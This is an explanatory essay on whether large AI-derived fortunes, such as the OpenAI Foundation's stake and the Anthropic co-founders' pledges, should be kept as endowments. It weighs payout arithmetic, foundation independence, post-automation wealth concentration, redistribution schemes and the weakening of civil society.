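# Endowed foundations as independent counterweights after an AI transition

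## What is an endowed foundation, and why keep one beyond an AI transition?

An endowed foundation is a grantmaking institution that pays for its work out of wealth it already owns. A donor or a company gives it assets, usually shares, bonds or land. The foundation invests them, spends part of the value each year and leaves the rest to earn a return. The invested assets are its endowment. If the endowment is large enough, the foundation can carry on for generations after the donor's death without selling goods or services or asking the public for money.

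The modern endowed foundation grew out of the American industrial fortunes of the decades after the Civil War. The oil magnate John D. Rockefeller and the steelmaker Andrew Carnegie set up bureaucratic institutions to work on the root causes of social problems, as Pollard (2026) recounts in the Associated Press report *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

AI companies are now creating fortunes on that scale or larger, and much of the money is already held by foundations or pledged to charity. Its holders have to decide how fast to spend it. The AI transition is the period in which AI may come to do most economically valuable work and institutions adjust to the change. A foundation could spend everything on helping people through this period, or it could keep an endowment for afterwards, on the theory that needs may be greater by then and that lasting institutions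 with their own money may be rare.

### Assets, returns, payout and control

A founding document states the foundation's purpose, and a board has legal control. The board chooses the investments, sets the budget, hires the chief executive and, in many foundations, picks its own successors. Nobody owns the foundation, so no shareholder can sell it, and the public cannot vote the board out. How much the purpose limits the board depends on its wording. For example, the board of the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that holds a large stake in the maker of ChatGPT, could fund almost anything under its stated mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking) "benefits all of humanity".

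How long the money lasts depends mostly on the annual return after inflation and costs, *r*, and the payout rate, *p*, which is the share of its assets that the foundation spends each year. To a first approximation, the endowment's real value is multiplied by (1 + *r* − *p*) each year. Suppose a foundation has $10 billion and *r* is a steady 5%. If it spends 5% a year, it can give $500 million a year in today's money indefinitely. If it spends 8%, the endowment shrinks by 3% a year and halves in about 23 years. If it spends 3%, the endowment grows by 2% a year and doubles in about 35 years.

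By the same arithmetic, if that foundation used up all its money in equal yearly amounts, it could spend about $800 million a year for twenty years, or $1.3 billion a year for ten. To last forever, it therefore gives up more than a third of the yearly budget it could have had over the next two decades. It gives up less when returns are higher. At a return of 10%, it could spend $1 billion a year forever, or only about $1.17 billion a year for twenty years.

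Actual returns are never this steady, and a foundation whose endowment is all in one company's shares can lose half of it in a bad year, whatever its payout rate. American law requires private foundations to distribute roughly 5% of their investment assets each year. Donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts that a donor opens with a sponsoring charity, have no such requirement.

### Perpetual and spend-down foundations

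A perpetual foundation has no planned end date and spends slowly enough to preserve its capital. The Rockefeller Foundation, founded in 1913, is one. A spend-down foundation plans to use up its assets and close by a set date; the Gates Foundation announced in 2025 that it would do so by the end of 2045. People who favour permanence point out that nobody can foresee the problems of the next century, that some work needs decades of support, and that invested money grows. People who favour spending down point out that present needs are more certain than future ones, and that solving a problem early can stop it from compounding. Donors also worry about value drift, an institution's gradual move away from its founding purposes, and those who spend everything while alive can see where the money goes.

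Many of the new AI donors seem inclined to give quickly. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told Pollard that AI wealth carries a sense of "extreme peril" and of great promise, which should push its owners to act more urgently than earlier generations did. Alexander Berger, who runs the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, has said that his organisation may grow partly because it wants to spend faster. But Soskis also finds that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Giving away billions well takes staff, and it takes recipients who can absorb the money. A donor who spends slowly can end up with something close to a perpetual foundation without ever deciding to create one.

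### How much money is at stake

The largest case is the OpenAI Foundation. In October 2025 OpenAI finished restructuring its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a stated public purpose. The Foundation received about 26% of the company, plus rights to more shares. The New York Times later obtained the Foundation's tax filing for that year. The newspaper's report, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), put the Foundation's holdings on 31 December 2025 at about $167 billion, made up of $140.2 billion of equity in the company and $26.8 billion of rights to shares. That made it the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets, ahead of Harvard University and of the country's largest private foundations, the Gates Foundation and the Lilly Endowment. The stake has almost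 certainly gained value since.

In the same year the Foundation gave about $41 million to over 200 organisations. That is about 0.025% of $167 billion, whereas a 5% payout rate would have meant more than $8 billion. The comparison is a little unfair because the Foundation had only about $14 million on hand when 2025 began and held the big stake for only about the last two months of the year.

Its spending in 2026 is a better guide. Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, announced in March that the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year in life sciences, jobs, community programmes and AI resilience, its name for work on the risks that more capable AI brings. Taylor's *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) includes in this sum early instalments of an older $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and AI resilience. Grants since then include more than $125 million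 for open scientific datasets (Mahajan and Trefethen, *Public Data for Health*, 2026) and $50 million for 163 American nonprofits (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026). By early December the Foundation had approved $1 billion of grant commitments in eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to the Chinese financial site 东方财富网 (*OpenAI基金会据悉持有价值1670亿美元股份 跻身全美最大慈善机构之列*, 2026).

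The Foundation has kept to its plan, but the plan is small relative to its assets. One billion dollars is 0.6% of $167 billion, so almost any positive return on the shares would exceed it. Even the full $25 billion is about 15% of the end-2025 holdings, and Taylor's note set no deadline for spending it. The note also included no closing date for the Foundation and no commitment to keep it open permanently. For now, its finances look like those of a perpetual foundation, but the low payout is weak evidence of what the board ultimately intends, because a new institution still hiring its first programme heads in the spring could hardly have spent much faster.

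Anthropic is the other large source. It listed its shares in November 2026, and its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. The Associated Press valued the pledge at $112 billion at the offer price of $83 a share. Each co-founder holds about 240 million shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*), so the pledge covers about 1.34 billion shares. On 3 December the stock closed at $121.04, according to the Chinese technology site 快科技 (2026, *Anthropic上演大反转*). At that price the pledged shares are worth about $163 billion, close to the value of the OpenAI Foundation's holdings a year earlier. Ten days earlier, when the stock closed at $87.64, they were worth about $118 billion.

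That sum has only been promised and may never become an endowment. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) takes its title from Anthropic's listing documents, which describe the pledges as expressions of intent with no legal force. The co-founders have not decided on timing, amounts or recipients. They also cannot sell most of their shares yet, because restrictions run for up to 365 days from 18 November 2026, with part of the holding eligible for release after about 180 days.

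Anthropic has also put 846.8 million shares, 5% of the total, into a Public Benefit Fund, worth about $102 billion at the early December price. Its employees have pledged stock worth about $23 billion, by one estimate that Canelakes cites, and the company will match their gifts with more shares.

In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Olson (2026) expects the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations. Over the next year or so, donors and boards will choose legal forms, trustees, payout rates and perhaps closing dates for sums that few philanthropists have handled. Some of those choices are hard to reverse. A board cannot recover money it has spent, so keeping the money preserves the option to spend it later, but waiting does less good if the best chances to help come early.

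### Counterweights

A foundation with a lasting endowment can act as a counterweight, meaning an institution able to oppose, expose or outlast a more powerful actor such as a state or a dominant company. It usually does this by funding others. It can pay for a lawsuit against a ministry, pay reporters or an outside laboratory to examine a company's products, or outlast a government by supporting scholars and archives until that government loses power.

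The idea is old. Alexis de Tocqueville, the French writer who toured the United States in the 1830s, argued in *Democracy in America* that nobles had once been strong enough to resist a king, but that the equal citizens of a democracy are each too weak to resist anyone. He thought they could defend themselves by forming voluntary associations. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith made a related point about markets in *American Capitalism* (1952). He argued that large firms were no longer restrained mainly by competition among sellers, but by organised power on the other side of the bargain, such as unions facing employers or big retail chains facing manufacturers. He called this countervailing power and believed it often needed the state's help to get started.

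An endowed foundation fits neither account neatly. Tocqueville's associations draw their strength from members, and Galbraith's unions and retailers have labour or custom that the other side needs. A foundation has no members and nothing to withhold in a bargain. It relies on its own money, which is an advantage if associations lose members or workers' labour loses its value. But a foundation can also lose touch with the people it is supposed to help without any effect on its finances.

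### Three parts of independence

To act as a counterweight, an institution needs independence as well as money. Independence here means that outsiders do not control its sources of income, appoint its board, or have the legal power to shut it down. An institution may be independent in one of these respects but not the others.

The OpenAI Foundation looks weakest in its income. Nearly all the wealth in its filing is shares, or rights to shares, in a single company. If the Foundation funded research that damaged OpenAI's business, it would cut its own future budget. A board can reduce that dependence by selling shares and buying a broad mix of other assets, as many older foundations have done with the stock their founders gave them.

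Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund is an example of control through ownership: it is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, so Anthropic can in principle replace managers whose plans it opposes. Anthropic has said it will publish more about the fund's governance in the coming months, and an arrangement with outside trustees would change this assessment.

A secure income and a self-governing board do not guarantee an institution's legal survival, because a state can still expropriate it, meaning take its assets. England's monasteries lived on rents from their own land and, at least in form, elected their own heads, but Henry VIII closed all of them between 1536 and 1540 and took their property.

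### The argument in five premises

The case for keeping an endowment beyond the AI transition, as a counterweight and for other needs, rests on five claims:

1. After the transition, the needs that a foundation could meet persist or grow.
2. Few other bodies could meet those needs independently.
3. An endowed foundation would in fact act on them.
4. The foundation would survive until then with its purpose intact.
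5. Keeping the money for that time does more good than spending it sooner.

Few writers defend the whole argument. Most accept one or two of its premises, often for reasons unrelated to foundations. Taylor's note does not use the argument to justify keeping OpenAI shares. The following sections test each premise separately.

The claim about needs depends on what the world looks like once machines do most of the work. Wealth might stay in few hands. Civil society, meaning the charities, unions, churches, campaign groups and independent media outside government and business, might weaken. New questions might arise that no existing funder cares about, such as whether AI systems that may have experiences or interests matter morally for their own sake. If the transition instead leaves nearly everyone rich and well represented, much of the case for a reserve disappears.

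The claim that endowed foundations are scarce needs its own evidence, because a need can be great and still have plenty of funders. The present boom could even make them common, if a dozen AI fortunes all became perpetual foundations.

The third premise is easy to overlook. A foundation may have the money and freedom to challenge a powerful actor and still prefer to fund hospitals. The OpenAI Foundation's current funding gives only modest reason to expect that it would choose the challenge. Its three priority programmes cover life sciences, AI resilience, and civil society and philanthropy. The closest they come to counterweight work is independent testing of AI models, which Taylor lists as an aim, and grants to community journalism, which are part of the $50 million round. Both could grow, but neither is a programme for checking concentrated power.

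One premise covers both survival and purpose because an endowment that lasts a century but ends up serving other purposes has failed, just as one seized by a government has. The final premise compares spending later with spending early. Even if the first four hold, a dollar spent in 2027 on making the transition go well might do more than several dollars spent on its aftermath. A foundation could also do both, for example by spending nine tenths of its money early and endowing the rest.

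The argument needs all five premises to be true, so it is weaker than any one of them. If each had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, all five would be true only about a third of the time. In practice the chances are related, and in one case the same condition strengthens one premise and weakens another. A counterweight would be most valuable in a world where a few governments or companies hold most of the power, but an independent endowment would also have the most trouble surviving there.

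## Would wealth stay concentrated after the transition?

Wealth is already very unequal. In the United States, the poorer half of households own less than 3% of household wealth and the richest 0.1% own 15%, according to figures cited by Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr (2026) in his speech *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*. Most people live on wages, which have historically made up 60 to 80% of income in rich countries. If the economy stopped needing people's work, those without assets could be left with very little. As of July 2026, however, Barr saw little evidence that AI was destroying jobs across the economy.

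In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel describe how wealth might stay concentrated. They start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next unless states redistribute heavily, or a war or a spendthrift heir breaks up the large fortunes. He reasoned that the rich save a larger share of their income than the poor and earn higher returns on their savings. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right once machines can do all the work. They don't predict when that will be.

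### Why saving by the rich has raised wages

Capital means everything productive besides labour, such as tools, factories and computers. A second hammer is useful to a carpenter as a spare, but a tenth is nearly useless unless there is another worker to use it. So when the rich save and capital grows faster than the workforce, the return on each unit of capital falls, and wages rise because employers with idle equipment compete for workers.

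Whether capital owners as a group gain or lose depends on how quickly the return falls as capital grows. If the amount of capital doubles and the return on each unit drops by more than half, their total income shrinks. Trammell and Patel compare them to the owners of desert oases who keep digging until the desert is a swamp. The oasis owners have far more water to sell, but the price has fallen so far that they earn less in total than before.

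The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily firms can substitute capital for labour. It is the percentage by which firms change their ratio of capital to labour when the relative price of the two changes by 1%. In the textbook model with a constant σ, the ratio of capital income to wage income is proportional to (K/L)^((σ−1)/σ), where K is capital and L is labour. Suppose the capital share, the part of total income that goes to owners of assets, is 35%, and capital per worker then doubles. The capital share falls to about 25% if σ is 0.6, stays at 35% if σ is 1, and rises to about 43% if σ is 2.

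Most of the evidence puts σ below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, a result that is robust at least for the United States. They also point out that among technologically advanced countries, those with more capital per worker tend to have lower capital shares, which is hard to reconcile with Piketty's account. Inequality has sometimes grown for other reasons, but inequality caused by capital accumulation has tended to correct itself.

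### What full automation changes

Trammell and Patel use "full automation" to mean a world in which machines can make every good and service, or a close substitute for it, and in which capital is abundant. People may still have jobs, but production does not depend on their work. A new robot can be useful without a worker to operate it, and robots can build more robots. The return on capital then no longer falls fast enough to offset capital's growth, so capital's share of income rises towards 100% and a person's income comes to depend almost entirely on what they own.

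They measure the effect with the Gini coefficient, a scale of inequality from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. The US coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all Americans held the same mix of assets, the income coefficient would rise to about 0.75 as wages dwindled.

But rich and poor households hold different mixes of assets. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in housing, and an ordinary suburban house contributes nothing to making chips, robots or electricity. Company shares should do much better, and the richest 1% of households own 54% of the public shares that American households hold, while the bottom half own 1%. The Gini coefficient for those shares is over 0.9. Trammell and Patel therefore use 0.95 as an illustrative Gini coefficient for income after full automation. The highest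 national income Gini on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

The 0.95 is only an example, and the real figure depends partly on who captures the profits from AI. Barr describes one future in which competition makes AI a cheap commodity, and another in which a few firms keep pulling ahead because they have the most data and computing power and use AI to improve AI. Trammell and Patel acknowledge that most of the profit from past technologies went to the owners of things those technologies made more useful, and much less went to the developers. If AI follows that pattern, the gains would be spread across more companies, but would still go mostly to people who already own shares.

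### Why the gap could keep widening

Inequality would settle at a level like 0.95 if everyone faced the same tax rate, saved the same fraction of their income, earned the same return and suffered no shocks. Trammell and Patel expect saving and returns to differ. When nearly all income comes from investments, a family's wealth grows each year by roughly its rate of return times the fraction of that return it saves. If a rich family saves 90% of a 10% return and a poorer one saves half of an 8% return, their fortunes grow by 9% and 4% a year. The ratio between them doubles about every 15 years and grows about 110-fold in a century. In today's economy, the rich family's saving would also push up wages, which would help the poorer family catch up.

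The rich have historically saved more. They can also earn higher returns, because the fixed costs of good investment advice are small relative to a large fortune. Piketty found that between 1980 and 2010 the largest American university endowments earned the highest returns. Large investors also have better access to private companies, whose share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Trammell and Patel attribute this rise mainly to the growing importance of assets that outsiders find hard to value, such as secret technology. A large investor can pay analysts to assess these assets, so it will offer more for the shares than the public would.

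The gap in returns is the weakest part of the argument. On Patel's podcast in June 2026, Trammell guessed that investing in the whole economy will keep getting easier for ordinary people, and expected OpenAI and Anthropic to list their shares before too long. Anthropic did so that November, in the record offering that the Associated Press reported.

But the case for a reserve holds even if inequality does not grow without limit. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* considers a future in which AI advisers earn everyone the same return, so the distribution of wealth stays roughly as it was when the transition ended. A foundation planning for the decades afterwards would face much the same concentration of ownership either way.

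### Why fortunes would turn over more slowly

Most of today's richest families were not among the richest in 1900, and Trammell and Patel give reasons this turnover might fade. New entrepreneurs overtake old money because founders and early employees own much of a young company while it grows fastest. If AI systems start and run the companies, those gains go to whoever owns the systems. Young workers now save from their wages and live on the savings in old age, but without substantial wages they would have little to save. Their wealth would then depend on how much their parents had per child and how much of it the parents passed on.

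Heirs would still squander fortunes, but a family that spent its capital could never earn it back. Trammell and Patel expect rich families to foresee this and limit their descendants' control of the money, using trusts that pay out slowly or AI agents that stick to a fixed investment policy. Much longer lives would also keep money with the people who made it. By the same logic, Trammell and Patel expect foundations that spend slowly to gain a growing share of income.

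Astral Codex Ten suggests that very large families might divide the fortunes, but that this probably wouldn't matter much because some plutocrats would not have large families. The economist Alex Imas, who works at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, made a more serious objection on Patel's podcast: rich people usually want admiration as well as money, and the industrial magnates of the past ended up building libraries. Trammell replied that a few people who kept saving without limit would be enough to keep wealth concentrated. Such misers have always existed, but their heirs wasted the money or their foundations spent it. If that stopped happening, the people who never stopped saving would eventually own most of the economy.

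The arithmetic seems right, but it assumes that nothing interrupts the process for a very long time. The first few decades after a transition matter more to a foundation deciding now, and over that period the initial distribution of AI wealth probably affects concentration more than differences in how much people save.

### How far could labour's share fall?

The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI could raise capital's share of income substantially but doubts that it would reach 100%. In his model, the share can reach 100% either because people become worse value than machines at every task, so that labour is worth nothing, or because labour keeps some value but capital grows without end, until wages are a trivial part of total income.

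Capital can grow without limit only if investors always find it worthwhile to add more. Albrecht supposes that savers want a net return of 3 to 5% a year, after depreciation. If new models keep making AI hardware obsolete, it might lose 30% of its value each year, and machines would then have to earn at least 33% a year, however many of them there already were. If the return ever dropped below that, accumulation would stop, with capital's share of income at perhaps 70 or 80%. Albrecht adds that rapid progress encourages accumulation by making machines good substitutes for people, but also discourages it by making last year's machines obsolete.

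Albrecht's argument is a good reason not to treat a zero labour share as the default. It is weaker support for the claim that wealth would be widely held, because he deliberately uses the split between wages and capital income as a stand-in for inequality and sets aside who owns the capital. If wages fell from 60% of income to 30%, workers could still be better off in absolute terms, provided the economy more than doubled. But capital owners would collect 70% of all income, and a small minority would still own most of the capital.

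In *What will be scarce?*, Imas argues that labour's share of income could stay high because the number of people is limited. Some services are worth more because a person provides them, such as a doctor delivering a diagnosis and offering comfort. Imas calls these services the relational sector. If machines make everything else plentiful, people might spend most of their money on one another's time.

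In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell shows how spending could shift from machine-made goods to human services as people get richer. In his example, a person's satisfaction is 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L), where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L is that of human services. The maximum satisfaction from machine-made goods is ten times the maximum from human services. But once the person has plenty of machine-made goods, doubling the supply adds almost nothing, so nearly all spending goes to human services.

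Trammell still thinks it more likely that labour's share will fall towards zero, mainly because people keep inventing new things to want. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the rest of their income on singers, but they bought cars and smartphones instead. Human services also take up the customer's time, and an evening at a concert becomes less appealing once there are more enjoyable ways to spend it. Wages might rise even as they shrink relative to the whole economy.

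Imas declines to make a forecast because, for most kinds of work, nobody has good data on how much more people would pay to have a human do it. If the relational sector were large, it would weaken the case for a reserve more than Albrecht's objection does, because people whose work is in demand have an income and can withhold their labor.

### Would people still own the capital?

In *Dos Capital*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that extreme inequality follows from Trammell and Patel's premises. But he objects to their unstated assumptions that people will keep owning most of the capital and investing it sensibly even though AI systems far outthink them, and that everyone will keep respecting property claims from before the transition, even claims to galaxies. He thinks it more natural to expect that AI systems, if they could own property, would invest better than people and end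 up with nearly all of it.

An endowment is one of those property claims. If they were no longer honored, power might be more concentrated than ever, but a foundation's shares would be worthless and it could not act as a counterweight. Given Mowshowitz's objection, the counterweight argument can hold only in futures where machines do most of the work and the law still protects human property. A foundation can reasonably plan for those futures, because its savings would be useful only in them, but it should discount the value of waiting by the chance that they never arrive.

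### Could states spread the wealth?

Trammell and Patel do not think extreme inequality is inevitable. As long as democracy lasts, they expect redistribution to become easier for two reasons. Governments would no longer need to let people keep high earnings to encourage hard work and enterprise. And voters tend to see income from capital, especially inherited capital, as less deserved than wages, so they may be more willing to tax it.

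Capital is hard to tax mainly because it can move. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, one of them raises its taxes, and all new investment goes to the other. The low-tax country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax one after about a decade if the return is 5% a year, but in less than a year if the return is 100%. Robot factories could also go almost anywhere, because they would not need a skilled local workforce. Trammell and Patel conclude that an effective tax on capital would need international agreement. They think full automation would also make that agreement harder to reach.

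Albrecht objects that even a worldwide tax could hurt workers. Suppose savers insist on earning 4% after tax, and a government takes half of all investment income. They will then invest only if they earn 8% before tax, so there will be less capital and lower wages. An international agreement prevents investors from moving capital abroad to avoid the tax, but it cannot force anyone to save. The loss of capital would be especially large in the world Trammell and Patel describe, where firms can easily replace workers with machines and robot factories can multiply quickly.

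This argument is strong while most people still depend on wages, but it weakens as wages become a smaller part of their income. Albrecht's calculation also leaves out what the government does with the revenue. As Mowshowitz notes, transfers can raise people's consumption even if a tax lowers their wages. Trammell and Patel concede that taxing capital would slow growth more than it does today, but they would accept slower growth to limit inequality.

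What a government taxes also affects who ends up with the capital. In a note added to the essay in January 2026, Trammell and Patel observe that a flat tax on consumption, paid out in equal sums to everyone, would avoid most of the damage to saving. But if large investors earn higher returns, a handful of people would still end up owning everything in the long run.

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Leonard Wossnig, 2026) finds a similar pattern in a less extreme economy, where automation rises but labour and capital remain complements. In its simulation of 2,000 households, the Gini coefficient for wealth settled at about 0.63 without taxes. An income tax that paid for a universal basic income lowered it only to about 0.58, while a 2% annual wealth tax lowered it to about 0.15. Wossnig treats the size of the wealth tax's effect as an upper limit because the model lets the state take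 over shares at book value without prices falling.

In Wossnig's results, when taxes comfortably covered spending, the state gradually used its surpluses to buy a majority of the economy's shares. Households became more equal, but control of the capital moved to the government, which would worry anyone who wants a counterweight to the state.

### Income and a say

After the transition, people without assets would need both an income and some influence over how society is run. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) helps separate these two needs by ordering the main proposals for sharing AI wealth from those that give ordinary people the least control over capital to those that give them the most.

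| Scheme | Who controls the capital | What people without assets get |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropic giving | Its private owners | Whatever the owners choose to give |
| Universal basic income | Its private owners, within the tax and company law that voters support | Regular cash from the state |
| Sovereign wealth fund | The state, as a shareholder | Dividends passed on by the state |
| Universal basic capital | Citizens, as shareholders | Dividends from their own shares |
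| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Citizens, who can also shut down particular machines | Dividends and direct power over equipment |

Trammell and Ho describe a "philanthropic equilibrium" in which the owners of the robots value one another's cooperation, and one condition of that cooperation happens to be that each owner gives money to everyone else every year. Nobody could force the owners to keep giving, and a quarrel among them might end the arrangement. Trammell and Ho know of no one who proposes to rely on it.

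A universal basic income has a milder form of the same weakness. On Patel's podcast, Imas worried that people living on a government cheque would be at the mercy of whoever was in office. Trammell and Ho think this worry can be too fatalistic. Rich countries still support large numbers of elderly and disabled people whose work the market does not value highly. But these recipients live among workers and taxpayers who expect to be old one day, and a population with no economic role would be a much harder test of whether such support lasts.

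If states passed the test and redistributed generously, material need within those countries would largely disappear, at little cost. In an economy that produced $1 million per person each year, a 2% levy would pay everyone $20,000 a year. Mowshowitz likewise argues that a very small tax would be enough, as long as someone could still enforce it.

Material need could remain in other countries. Poor countries have caught up by importing equipment and methods that make their underused workers more productive, and Trammell and Patel expect this to stop working once machines can run without workers. In Wossnig's model of a country that rents its AI from abroad, foreigners gradually come to own about 70% of the country's capital, and a wealth tax on residents would not cover that share. American voters might vote themselves a generous income but send little of it to Nigeria. A foundation that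 wanted to relieve poverty after the transition would therefore have the strongest case for spending its money outside the countries that own the machines.

People in rich countries would lack influence too, to a degree that depends on the scheme. A basic income does not change who owns what. A sovereign wealth fund gives citizens influence only if they control the state. Universal basic capital goes further by giving each person shares that may carry votes. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) finds that it directly reduces inequality of ownership, but stresses that this effect would collapse if people could sell or accumulate their holdings. Even with that restriction, millions of small shareholders would find it hard to act together against a few large ones. Trammell and Ho's deliberately extreme answer is the kill switches, which would let people shut down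 machines much as workers now go on strike, but would be dangerous if implemented badly.

A foundation cannot hand out that kind of control without giving away its own capital. It can, however, pay for lawyers, reporters and researchers who work for people with an income but little leverage. This costs far less than supporting a population. A 5% payout from the OpenAI Foundation, a little over $8 billion a year, would come to about $25 for each American, but it would pay for many court cases and newsrooms.

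## Would civil society weaken once human labour is worth little?

Most people can defend their interests without a foundation, by joining unions, giving to charities and subscribing to newspapers. Much of the money for these organisations comes from wages, and they have some of their influence because employers and governments need people's work. If machines took over that work, both the money and the influence could shrink.

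### How automation could weaken civic groups

Unions would probably lose income first, because many of them charge dues in proportion to wages. A union with a million members who each earn $60,000 and pay 1.5% in dues collects $900 million a year. If half of them lose their jobs to machines, the union loses about half its income when it needs the money most. Charities and campaign groups that rely on small gifts would have a similar problem. A generous basic income could make up some of the loss, but it would not make strikes effective again. Strikes work because the employer loses output it cannot easily replace, whereas an employer whose machines can do the job would keep its output and save the strikers' wages.

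Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend this reasoning to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They use the term for a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state, which could happen without any AI system seizing power. People influence all three explicitly when they vote, boycott or strike, and implicitly because no economy or government has ever functioned without human work. Kulveit and colleagues think the implicit influence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

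Citizens have some power over the state because it needs their taxes and military service, and rulers have often had to grant rights in return. The need for skilled workers also led autocracies such as South Korea and Taiwan to invest in schools and the rule of law. Kulveit and colleagues count this investment among the reasons both countries later became democracies.

A formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood shows how far this dependence could fall. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) uses it to calculate the most a government can raise from taxes on labour. As a share of GDP, this maximum is (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)), where α is the capital share and ε measures how much taxable work shrinks as the tax rises. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is about 46% of GDP when the capital share is 40%, but only about 18% when it is 80%. In the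 second case, the government would have to raise most of its money elsewhere, and it would lose less revenue by neglecting its workers.

Soldiers and police may matter even more than taxpayers. A government cannot treat its security forces, or the communities they come from, too badly, because those forces might refuse orders or let others overthrow it, whereas a drone fleet would obey whoever controlled it. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the East German forces waiting nearby did not fire. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan found that, between 1900 and 2006, nonviolent campaigns against governments and occupiers succeeded about twice as often as violent ones, partly because large, peaceful crowds persuaded more soldiers and officials to change sides.

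Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar point using the history of weapons in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays on AI and political power. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite in chariots could dominate the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm a large part of the population, and power then spread more widely. Autonomous weapons could concentrate power again if only a few governments or companies could afford good ones.

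Kulveit and colleagues expect people to get more of their news, advice and companionship from AI systems, which would leave less time for other parts of civil society, such as newspapers, churches and clubs. Like Imas, they also worry that the state would gain power over people who depend on its payments.

### The comparison with oil-rich states

No country has automated most of its work, but some governments already earn most of their income without relying much on their citizens. Political scientists call them rentier states because their income comes from rents, usually from oil. Such a state has less reason to educate future taxpayers, and it can buy the loyalty of its army and richest families. The geographer Richard Auty coined the term "resource curse" in 1993 to describe the slow growth of many resource-rich countries. Later researchers also applied it to corruption, conflict and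 dictatorship.

Drago and Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* describes the same problem with AI as the resource. They argue that governments and companies look after people either because people earn them money or because people can threaten their hold on power. Once AI earns the money, the first reason disappears. They expect AI to do more damage than oil. An oil state still needs people to run its ministries and army, and has a reason to develop other industries because the wells will eventually run dry. AI keeps improving and could replace the officials and soldiers too.

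Even among dictatorships, some oil states have done much more for their people than others. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Deaths of young children per thousand births fell from 159 in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea, where most people stayed very poor. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by arguing that rulers pay for welfare when they fear revolt.

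Omanis gained far better public services but little freedom to organise. CIVICUS Monitor's *In Numbers*, which rates how freely people can associate, protest and speak in 198 countries and territories, moved Oman to its worst category, "closed", in 2025. A state can relieve material need and still suppress civil society, so a generous basic income would not by itself remove the case for counterweights.

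Researchers disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil exporters were less democratic than other countries, even after accounting for income. But a country may have both oil and a dictator for unrelated reasons. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore followed individual countries over time, in some cases back to 1800. In 2011 they reported that countries did not generally become less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals.

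Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data in 2014 and found that oil did hinder democracy, but only from about 1980. During the 1970s, many governments had nationalised their oil industries and begun to collect money that foreign companies used to keep. *Dutch Disease and the Resource Curse* (2026), a review of this literature, concludes that the curse may be less widespread than researchers once thought, depending on which outcomes they study.

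If Andersen and Ross are right, the outcome depends on who controls the revenue. The comparison with AI is then less direct, because private companies own the leading AI systems. Their governments would become rentier states only by taxing or taking over much of the profit. Irwin and colleagues warn that AI companies could avoid taxes by moving their intellectual property to affiliates in low-tax countries. Some governments might then be short of money and weak in their dealings with AI companies, and civic groups would need to check the companies at least as much as the state.

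Established democracies seem to cope better with resource wealth. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway, the usual example, gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil, close to the one third that the Democratic Republic of Congo gets from mining. As a reader objected under the LessWrong post of *The Intelligence Curse*, the two countries differ in many other ways, so the contrast cannot prove that good institutions made the difference. But it does show that dependence on resource revenue alone predicts little.

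The resource evidence supports a moderate version of the intelligence curse. Money that does not come from citizens probably helps rulers who already face weak checks to stay in power, but there is little sign that it has destroyed well-established democracies. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, may no longer be so well protected. The V-Dem Institute's annual *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) finds that the country lost its status as a liberal democracy in 2025 for the first time in over 50 years. Its score for Congress's ability to restrain the president fell by a third in one year, while its score for elections remained stable.

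### Can people have power without work?

Retired people are among the most powerful groups in rich democracies, even though they do not work. An article in *The Political Quarterly* argues that ageing democracies increasingly put older people's needs ahead of future economic performance. Older people vote in large numbers and have time for politics. AARP, an American association for people over 50, has about 38 million members, more than twice as many as all American unions combined.

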